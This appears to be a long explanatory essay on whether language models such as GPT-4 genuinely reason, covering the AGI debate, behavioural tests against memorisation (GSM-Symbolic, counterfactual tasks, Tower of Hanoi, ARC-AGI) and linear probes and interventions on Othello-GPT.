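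It is unclear how much similarity the inference requires. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro points out that people consider octopuses intelligent because octopuses solve new problems, although their brains are very unlike ours. He also describes a 2017 experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. When their turn came, the observers rolled the nearest ball, even though the demonstrator had moved one further away. The bees, whose brains have around a million neurons, had apparently learned something more general than a sequence of movements.

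Grzankowski could reply that bees are at least distant relatives of ours and have neurons. The more important difference is probably that GPT-4 may have read many descriptions of false-belief tests together with the right answers, whereas a bee cannot have read about rolling balls. Bubeck said he could not tell GPT-4 from an adult in its ability to reason about what other people think. Grzankowski's objection is a serious problem for that claim, particularly where GPT-4 passed tests that psychologists had already published. It is a smaller problem for tasks new to both the model and the people it is compared with, although even then the model and the people might succeed for different reasons.

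### Could GPT-4 have been a mimic?

Grzankowski's second objection would apply even to a perfectly designed test. Almost everyone accepts that something could imitate intelligent behaviour without being intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, but Grzankowski says that people do not consider it intelligent. So unless intelligence is just a matter of behaving in the right way, the tester needs some further reason to think that GPT-4 is not merely imitating intelligence.

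GPT-4 might follow a script, like Block's machine, or be flexible but insensitive to meaning, like the octopus. The novel tasks are good evidence against a script. If nobody had ever drawn a unicorn in TikZ, GPT-4 could not have retrieved the drawing, and it is even less likely to have stored a response to that particular program with the horn removed. Grzankowski accepts that new combinations of subjects control for memorisation to some extent.

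A new task can still have familiar parts. GPT-4 had presumably seen TikZ drawings of other things and many descriptions of unicorns. It might have learned which shapes usually go with "body" and "legs" in drawing code, and that unicorns have horns, and combined the two. Someone could call that a patchwork of associations, but a critic could reply that a patchwork that still works when a tester removes the horn is most of what it takes to have the concept of a unicorn. The drawing alone is not enough to decide between these views. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, it would help to know whether GPT-4 used the same internal feature for unicorns in code and in stories.

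We therefore still don't know whether GPT-4 was sensitive to meaning. More conversations of the same kind would not settle the question, because the octopus is also supposed to give suitable replies. But the fact that GPT-4 could have been a mimic does not show that it probably was, and Grzankowski himself calls mimicry a live possibility. Gilestro complains that many sceptics cannot say what evidence would change their minds, but this does not fit Grzankowski very well, since he says what kind of internal process would persuade him.

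Bubeck guessed that GPT-4's training data was so large and varied that the model had to become intelligent to make sense of it. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" and thought researchers might need decades to find out whether it was correct.

Bubeck supported the guess with a small experiment from a Microsoft project called LEGO. The researchers trained one network on systems of linear equations and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training data, but failed with four or five. The second could solve all of them. Bubeck inferred that the varied data had forced the second network to learn more general principles. He may be right, but the result is only behavioural evidence.

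Bubeck knew that such questions would need closer study. He compared studying GPT-4 to trying to learn the physics of water from a waterfall, which is a poor place to start. He wanted controlled experiments on small models, along with simple mathematical theories of how those models learn. His plans for future research were fairly close to Grzankowski's, and the two disagreed mainly about how much anyone could already conclude about GPT-4.

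### What other scientists objected to in 2023

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, responded within a day or so in an essay that Communications of the ACM reprinted. He thought the claim was too vague to be worth much, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. His more serious complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so outsiders could not check how new the tasks were to the model. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had also told Marcus that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data, which meant that a question the model had answered wrongly could later be part of its training.

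Outsiders could not repeat the tests properly either. The researchers had used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. A silly answer to the egg puzzle from the public version would therefore not show that the published answer was unrepresentative. Even the public version is now largely unavailable for testing, since OpenAI removed it from its service for developers in October 2026.

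Some of the criticism was about tone. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of using the research paper format for public relations, and pointed out that the researchers themselves admitted their approach was informal. Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) quotes Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois, who thought the paper showed some interesting phenomena and then made "really over-the-top claims". The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted the whole approach, saying that people naturally see complicated machines as human and that a constant contest between AI and people was the wrong way to think about such systems.

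The study also has a selection problem, because much of it consists of conversations that the researchers chose to have and chose to print. They printed failures as well as successes, and Ece Kamar, one of the Microsoft researchers, acknowledged that GPT-4's behaviour was not always consistent. But without a list of tasks and a marking scheme fixed in advance, readers cannot estimate how often GPT-4 succeeds at tasks like the unicorn. The study makes a reasonable case that GPT-4 could do surprising things that no earlier system could, but its evidence is not strong enough to call GPT-4 an early AGI.

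Outsiders also could not have followed Grzankowski's advice, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights. His own examples come from much smaller models, such as GPT-2 Small, which has about 117 million weights. He mentions estimates of 1.7 trillion for GPT-4. So in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could properly check the claim by either method.

### What people now mean by general intelligence

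Older ideas of general intelligence often included having a body. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposal, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should be able to go into a stranger's house and make coffee, which GPT-4 could not attempt.

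Bubeck had a less physical idea of general intelligence. He said that using GPT-4 had made it seem concrete to him, as the ability to understand and reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out a lot of human work, including most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve.

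In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and how good it is at each. To score models against this definition, they took ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception, from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both were particularly bad at storing new long-term memories.

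This is a big improvement on recognising intelligence when one sees it, because a critic can say exactly which score is wrong and why. But it does not mean that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to AGI. The missing abilities could be much harder to build than the ones it had, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally.

Grzankowski's first objection also applies to the definition. Psychologists worked out the list of abilities largely by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people. A person who scores very well on vocabulary is likely to be fairly good at many other things, but the same score from a language model might be little evidence of any other ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by testing the abilities separately, but they still need each test to measure the same thing in a model as in a person.

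### Has AI reached it?

At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on that period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with that model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that he also said he personally thought "we're there", and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a definition or a test, which makes their claims harder to assess than the Microsoft researchers' claim about GPT-4.

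OpenAI had impressive results, including a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle environments. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisation running the test did not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The puzzles are closed environments that behave completely predictably, unlike most situations in which people need intelligence.

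Other supporters have given fuller arguments. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a comment in *Nature* that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They thought critics were asking for perfection and mastery of every field, which no human has.

Mollick reached a more cautious verdict after trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in the autumn of 2026. He called it "almost" AGI because its abilities were still so uneven that it was well behind people on important parts of many tasks. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it, although he could find no public instructions for controlling the keyboard.

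Like Bubeck, Mollick had early access and chose the tasks himself. His tasks were much harder than drawing a unicorn. A game that runs on a real device is also easier to judge than an elegant answer about eggs, but the evidence is still only a handful of cases.

In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus says he is modestly optimistic about AGI but does not expect large language models to lead to it, because he thinks their recurring technical problems are inherent in the technology. Many researchers had similar doubts in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were making a forecast and had not seen the models that people are arguing about now, so the survey cannot settle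 what those models can do.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is close but has not arrived. In October 2026 he expected it within two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Earlier that year he had said that AI systems still needed to learn continuously from new experience, remember better and reason more consistently. More than three years before, Bubeck had named learning and memory as GPT-4's two main gaps. Progress on them has apparently been much slower than progress in mathematics or programming.

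Bubeck had hoped mathematics would provide a decisive test. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 could not discover new knowledge, and that there would be "no ambiguity" once an AI could prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. He imagined a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

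In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpoge, announced that he had completed a proof of it with Claude, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. If the proof is correct, it meets Bubeck's test, although a mathematician and a model produced it together.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. A critic answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks general intelligence includes learning physical skills quickly, but it does not apply to Mollick's definition, which covers only work on a computer. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not settle the argument,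 because the two sides were applying different criteria.

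## Ruling out memorised answers and shortcuts by behavioural tests

In the Dallas example, a tester could ask about an obscure village or a fictional Texas, which would make the model less likely to answer from a stored link. Researchers have built more systematic tests of this kind.

### Questions the model may have seen before

Bubeck and his colleagues distrusted the usual benchmarks because of data contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people post exams and their solutions online.

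Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noticed a possible case of memorised answers in the AIME, a mathematics exam for American high-school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so it was probably a little easier, but the models did worse on it. The 2024 questions had been online for a year longer, so the models may have seen them in training.

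One remedy, which Bubeck also tried, is to write new questions. Keller and Eisenmann describe studies that did this to test whether GPT-4 could keep track of what other people believe. GPT-4 did about as well as people on published tests, but scored about 10 percentage points below them on every task in a set that researchers built from scratch. For another study, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but memory seems to explain some but not all of GPT-4's success.

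A new question can still be very similar to an old one, so testers often start with a familiar question and change one thing about it.

### Changing the names, the numbers and the wording

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers.

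Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. This problem can be turned into a template in which somebody picks $x$ pieces of fruit on the first day, $y$ on the second and $2x$ on the third, so the answer is $3x + y$. If Sofia picks 31 pears on the first day and 47 on the second, the template gives her a total of 140. A model that has only memorised "190" will get Sofia's problem wrong, while a model that adds up the three days should do as well on her problem as on Oliver's.

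Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that don't affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and mentions that five of those he picked on Sunday were a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

A third change made the problems longer. In the original, a 60-minute phone call might cost $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25 per cent off bills over $10, which makes the answer $18.

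These are the percentages that four of the models got right:

| Model | The 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | An extra clause that does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

GPT-4o scored almost the same with new names and numbers, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The two small models at the top of the table lost six to eight points, which might be due to contamination. With only 100 questions, a model that gets about 95 right has a standard error of roughly two points, so o1-preview's drop could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops from new names and numbers are not significant under the statistical assumptions some critics prefer.

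The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem beforehand usually did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. This seems plausible for the kiwis, since a number that follows "but" in a school problem usually has to be subtracted. Some of the other clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. It would help to know how often schoolchildren make the same mistakes.

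In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) review similar results in logic. GPT-4 and several other models had much more trouble with a proof when the premises came in an unhelpful order, although the order does not affect what follows from them. Together, these tests come close to the first of Højer's measurements, but they use accuracy instead of probabilities.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The reasoning model o1-preview handled irrelevant clauses better than GPT-4o, and later reasoning models may well do better still.

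### Changing the rules

A model could pass all of these tests if it had learned what to do with each type of school problem. As a stricter control, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks and changed an assumption in each that people usually leave unstated, such as that numbers are in base 10. A model with a general method should do about as well on these "counterfactual tasks" as on the originals, if the new versions are no harder.

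In base 9, for example, the digits stop at 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. In 35 + 46, the last digits add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 82. Somebody who slips back into base 10 will answer 81.

GPT-4 got all of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but 23.4 per cent in base 9. When Wu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, its scores were 98.2 per cent in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9.

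GPT-4 might have failed because it did not understand what base 9 was. To check, the researchers asked it which number follows a given one in base 9, for instance 20 after 18. It was right 90 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding the instructions can explain only a small part of the drop.

The results for other bases suggest that familiarity mattered a great deal. Without the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3 per cent in base 8 and 63.0 per cent in base 16, both of which programmers often use, but only 38.4 per cent in base 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is, and carrying works the same way in all of them, but a model has much less base 9 arithmetic to learn from.

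Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a task much like Bubeck's unicorn, asking it to write code that drew objects upside down or on their side without using a ready-made rotation command. Human judges accepted 82 of its 100 ordinary drawings but only 57 of the upside-down ones, and it struggled to produce a meaningful unicorn. The drawing that impressed Bubeck may therefore have depended partly on the unicorn being the usual way up, though many people would also find an upside-down unicorn hard to draw. In a task about placing objects by compass directions, GPT-4's score fell from 98 to 9 per cent when the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees.

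Wu and colleagues think the same model can both reason and recite. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and the models that did best on the ordinary versions usually did best on the altered ones too. The researchers admit that they could not always match the difficulty of the two versions. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it.

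GPT-4's base 9 score rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent when the prompt included 16 worked examples, with no change to its weights. Wu and colleagues emphasise that it still did better in base 10. But the improvement also shows that GPT-4 could do far better with some help than its original score suggested. Current reasoning models can work through the carries at much greater length, so two-digit sums in base 9 may no longer be a demanding test.

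### Making the puzzle bigger

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, whereas Shojaee and colleagues at Apple increased it in steps. A model with a general method for a puzzle should mainly need more time to solve a somewhat larger version.

One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The researchers tested reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as well as non-reasoning versions of the last two. They gave each model 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

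On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or slightly better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at eight.

Two further results were harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. And when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers took all this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how well reasoning models can generalise.

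Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, that the design of the test had caused much of the collapse. Lawsen's most damaging point concerns another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds three can take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues used such a boat for six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for not solving these impossible puzzles.

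This is a bad mistake, but it does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude could not find the 11-move solution to River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, yet it could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has fewer examples of River Crossing at that size, which would fit what Wu and colleagues found about number bases.

Lawsen's second point was that the models ran out of tokens. The limit was 64,000, and at about ten tokens a move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 and a 13-disk one some 82,000. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600. In an earlier draft, Lawsen had assumed that the models wrote out the whole position after every move, which would have capped them at six or seven disks, but readers pointed out that they do not. Lawsen now says that the models stop early by choice, and cites an output in which a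 model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could also explain the shorter chains of thought, but a few such outputs do not show how often it happened.

Small slips can also add up over a long answer. If each token is right with probability $p$, and the model never corrects itself, then all $T$ tokens are right with probability

$$P = p^T$$

If a model has an independent probability $p = 0.9999$ of getting each token right, it will get all 10,000 tokens right only 37 per cent of the time. Such accumulated errors do not seem to be the whole explanation here, however. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle 97 per cent of the time and was equally likely to slip on any move, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 78 per cent of the time. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its chain of thought were correct. It also made its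 first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant rate of slips does not predict.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list the moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for a proper statistical test. This shows that the models could state the method. But the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so they may have memorised the program, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had hoped to rule out by using puzzles.

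The two experiments measured different abilities. Shojaee and colleagues showed that models from early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in text. This does not mean that the models lacked the general method, since a person can understand the Tower of Hanoi and still make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. But Lawsen did not show that the models had worked out the method for themselves.

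### Making tasks that nobody has seen

These tests all start from something familiar, whereas the ARC-AGI tests use puzzles made to be new. Their designers intend the puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the tests.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule such as reflecting a shape or filling in a gap turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Because the rules differ between puzzles, remembering the answer to one helps little with the next. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but is harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that language models scored below 20 per cent on it while getting over 90 per cent in many subjects on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Newer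 models have since scored above 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5 gives the model's ARC-AGI-1 score as 97.5 per cent.

Even when the individual puzzles are new, their type becomes familiar. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, even carefully made fixed puzzles become vulnerable to overfitting once developers have training data aimed at them. A model can then do well because it has practised thousands of similar puzzles. This skill is more general than memorising answers but narrower than what the test is supposed to measure.

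The third version, released in March 2026, therefore consists of small interactive games. The player has to find out by exploring what the actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier preview with six games of eight to ten levels, in which every level introduced something new. The preview ranked programs by how many levels they completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, so there was a lot of room for trial and error. In the full version, the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a program that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

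People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize, the best score among the leading models at the March launch was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Because the score depends on efficiency, this does not mean Claude won one game in 200. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

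The two scores come from different harnesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. On each turn of a game, the harness has to show the model the current screen and pass its chosen action to the game. It may also determine how much of the earlier play the model can still see. This matters because the model's weights do not change as it plays, so whatever it has learned about the game has to be in the text or images it gets on the next turn.

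Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The extra 37 points came from changing the software around the model, so the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the fairer measure of progress between March and September.

The meaning of the gap depends on the claim. If the claim is that Astra together with OpenAI's software can master unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, 99.9 per cent is the relevant figure. If the claim is about the model alone, the adapter could account for part of that score, for example by keeping the important discoveries and dropping the rest. But the standard harness might also hold the model back, much as a person would struggle with a long calculation if someone kept taking away their notes.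 A tester could switch off the adapter's features one at a time and see whether the score falls.

Either score rules out a memorised list of moves much more convincingly than the unicorn drawing ruled out a memorised answer. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because the format had been public for months.

### What a pass or a failure can mean

A perfect score on a controlled test shows that the model has some general procedure, but not which one. A model that gets every base 9 sum right might carry nines, as in the example above. Or it might convert 35 and 46 to base 10 (32 and 42), add them to get 74, and convert that back to 82. Both procedures are general and give the same answer to every sum. They might lead to different mistakes, since a model that converts could make errors in the conversion, but the tester can't use mistakes to tell the procedures apart if the model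 makes none.

Failures are ambiguous in a different way, because someone can fail at a task they are able to do. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may muddle a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Wu and colleagues think people have the competence to do arithmetic in base 9 but may need extra time to show it.

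One of the false-belief tests that Keller and Eisenmann describe shows how hard this distinction is to apply. In the usual story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if they would believe the label. Other researchers later found that many such mistakes disappeared when the story explained that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. They concluded that the models could represent beliefs but lacked this background knowledge. They may be right, but the test was also meant to measure whether a model can work out what a character sees, and the added explanation gives the model that information.

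A defender of language models can always say that a better prompt would have brought out the missing ability, and Wu and colleagues accept that they can never rule this out. The defence is much more useful when its supporters say in advance which change to the prompt should help, because others can then test it. Lawsen tested one such change by asking for a program, and Wu and colleagues tested another by providing worked examples.

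Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, ask whether failures on difficult tasks show a hard limit on what a model has learned or only a soft one, and argue that external benchmarks cannot answer this. That seems a little too pessimistic, because the worked examples showed that GPT-4 could score above 38.6 per cent in base 9. But when nothing the tester tries makes any difference, the answers alone cannot show whether the model lacks the procedure or has it but does not use it.

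## Finding out whether the model represents the problem

If a model does base 9 sums by carrying nines, its activations should represent the carried digit at some point, although its answers cannot show whether they do. Researchers who look inside a model often start by checking for this kind of intermediate information, such as the state that Dallas is in or the positions of the pieces in a game. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations.

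### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations reflect that a sentence is about Texas. She collects a few thousand sentences, labels each one "Texas" or "not Texas", runs the model on them and saves the activations from one layer. She trains a probe to predict the labels from most of these activations and tests it on the rest, without changing the model's weights. If she repeats this for every layer, she also learns where in the model the property becomes detectable.

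The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

For example, if a model had only two numbers in each activation, a probe might learn $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, with a positive score meaning "Texas". A sentence about Houston with the activation $(1.5, 0.5)$ would score $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, so the probe would classify it as "Texas". A sentence about Oslo with the activation $(0.2, 1.0)$ would score $0.4 - 1 - 1 = -1.6$, which means "not Texas". The boundary between the two classifications is a straight line, and $w$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest.

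Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If there are three or more possible labels, the probe computes a score for each and picks the label with the highest score. A non-linear probe is a small neural network with a layer between the activation and the label, so it can also draw curved boundaries.

### What a good score leaves open

The activations for the sentence about Houston cannot hold more information about Texas than the sentence itself, which contains the word "Houston". A probe therefore tests whether the model has put that information into a form that a simple classifier can read. A high score can be misleading if the probe is flexible, because the probe itself might learn which city names are Texan from activations that merely preserve the names.

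One control is to train the same probe on random labels. The researcher could toss a coin for each city and label every sentence about that city with the result. Nothing in training would have led the model to represent these labels, so a probe that learns them well is probably memorising them. Another control is to probe a network of the same design whose weights are still random. Anything the probe can read from that network cannot be due to training.

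Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score $R$ with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that a classifier gets from a simple description of the input, without using the model. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

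With a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.9 has recovered half the gap.

When the input does not settle the answer, a probe's score should be compared with the best possible score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of the gap to the best possible score as before, so its lower score does not by itself show that the representation had broken down.

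These controls cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. Beckmann and Queloz explain that any model that efficiently compresses data from a complex process will have internal variables that correlate with parts of that process. Such a variable meets Dretske's criterion only if it also affects the model's output, so researchers also need interventions.

### A model that read only lists of moves

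Much of the debate about probes concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of every disc, and a disc may change colour many times.

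*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained each game only as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules, a picture of the board, or the information that C4 is next to C5. Because the moves were random, there was no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction was to spread probability over the legal moves.

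On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without the games that start with C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate on unseen games was only 0.02 per cent, which rules out memorisation as the explanation.

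Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes were wrong about 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error rate on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained model, but about 25 per cent on the untrained one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* warns that a non-linear probe might itself be computing the board. The same kind of probe could not recover the board from the untrained network's activations, which is some evidence against this. But training might have stored the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use, so the probe might still be computing the colours.

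### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it was the opponent's. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer, whereas linear probes using "black" and "white" had never got above about 75 per cent.

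A two-number example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the first number is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and the second is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "mine" can simply read the first number. But a disc is black when the two numbers are equal, so a probe for "black" needs a positive score at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$:

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$$

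Adding these shows that $b$ must be positive. The probe also needs a negative score at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and adding those two conditions shows that $b$ must be negative. So no linear probe can satisfy all these conditions, although a non-linear one can.

The new labels also suit the task, since the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions in the list. This suggests the distinction is part of how the model works, not just a convenient label.

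Garg later worked out how much of the board a classifier could predict from which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, without knowing about flips. It got about 80 per cent of squares right with either set of labels. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A classifier that also made rough estimates of flips would raise the baseline, but the probe's score is so close to perfect that such estimates are unlikely to explain it.

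### Changing a disc inside the model

Suppose B6 is mine, C6 and D6 are yours, and E6 is empty. I can play E6, because your two discs would then lie between two of mine. If D6 were mine instead, E6 would no longer be legal along that row. Researchers can make this change on the model's internal board without changing the list of moves in the input. If the model uses that board, it should then stop predicting E6, unless another line makes the move legal.

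Li and colleagues made such changes by gradually adjusting the activations until the non-linear probe's output changed to the new disc. They had to do this at several layers, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc using information from earlier moves. For each of 1,000 positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it included and any legal moves it left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the intervention were marked against the altered board.

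They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was only 0.06 errors. The model cannot have learned what to do on these boards from examples.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler intervention. They took the direction that their linear probe had learned for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and added a multiple of it to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

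Changing a disc's colour this way led to 0.10 errors per position, and erasing a disc led to 0.02. A single addition also gives the intervention fewer ways to have unintended effects.

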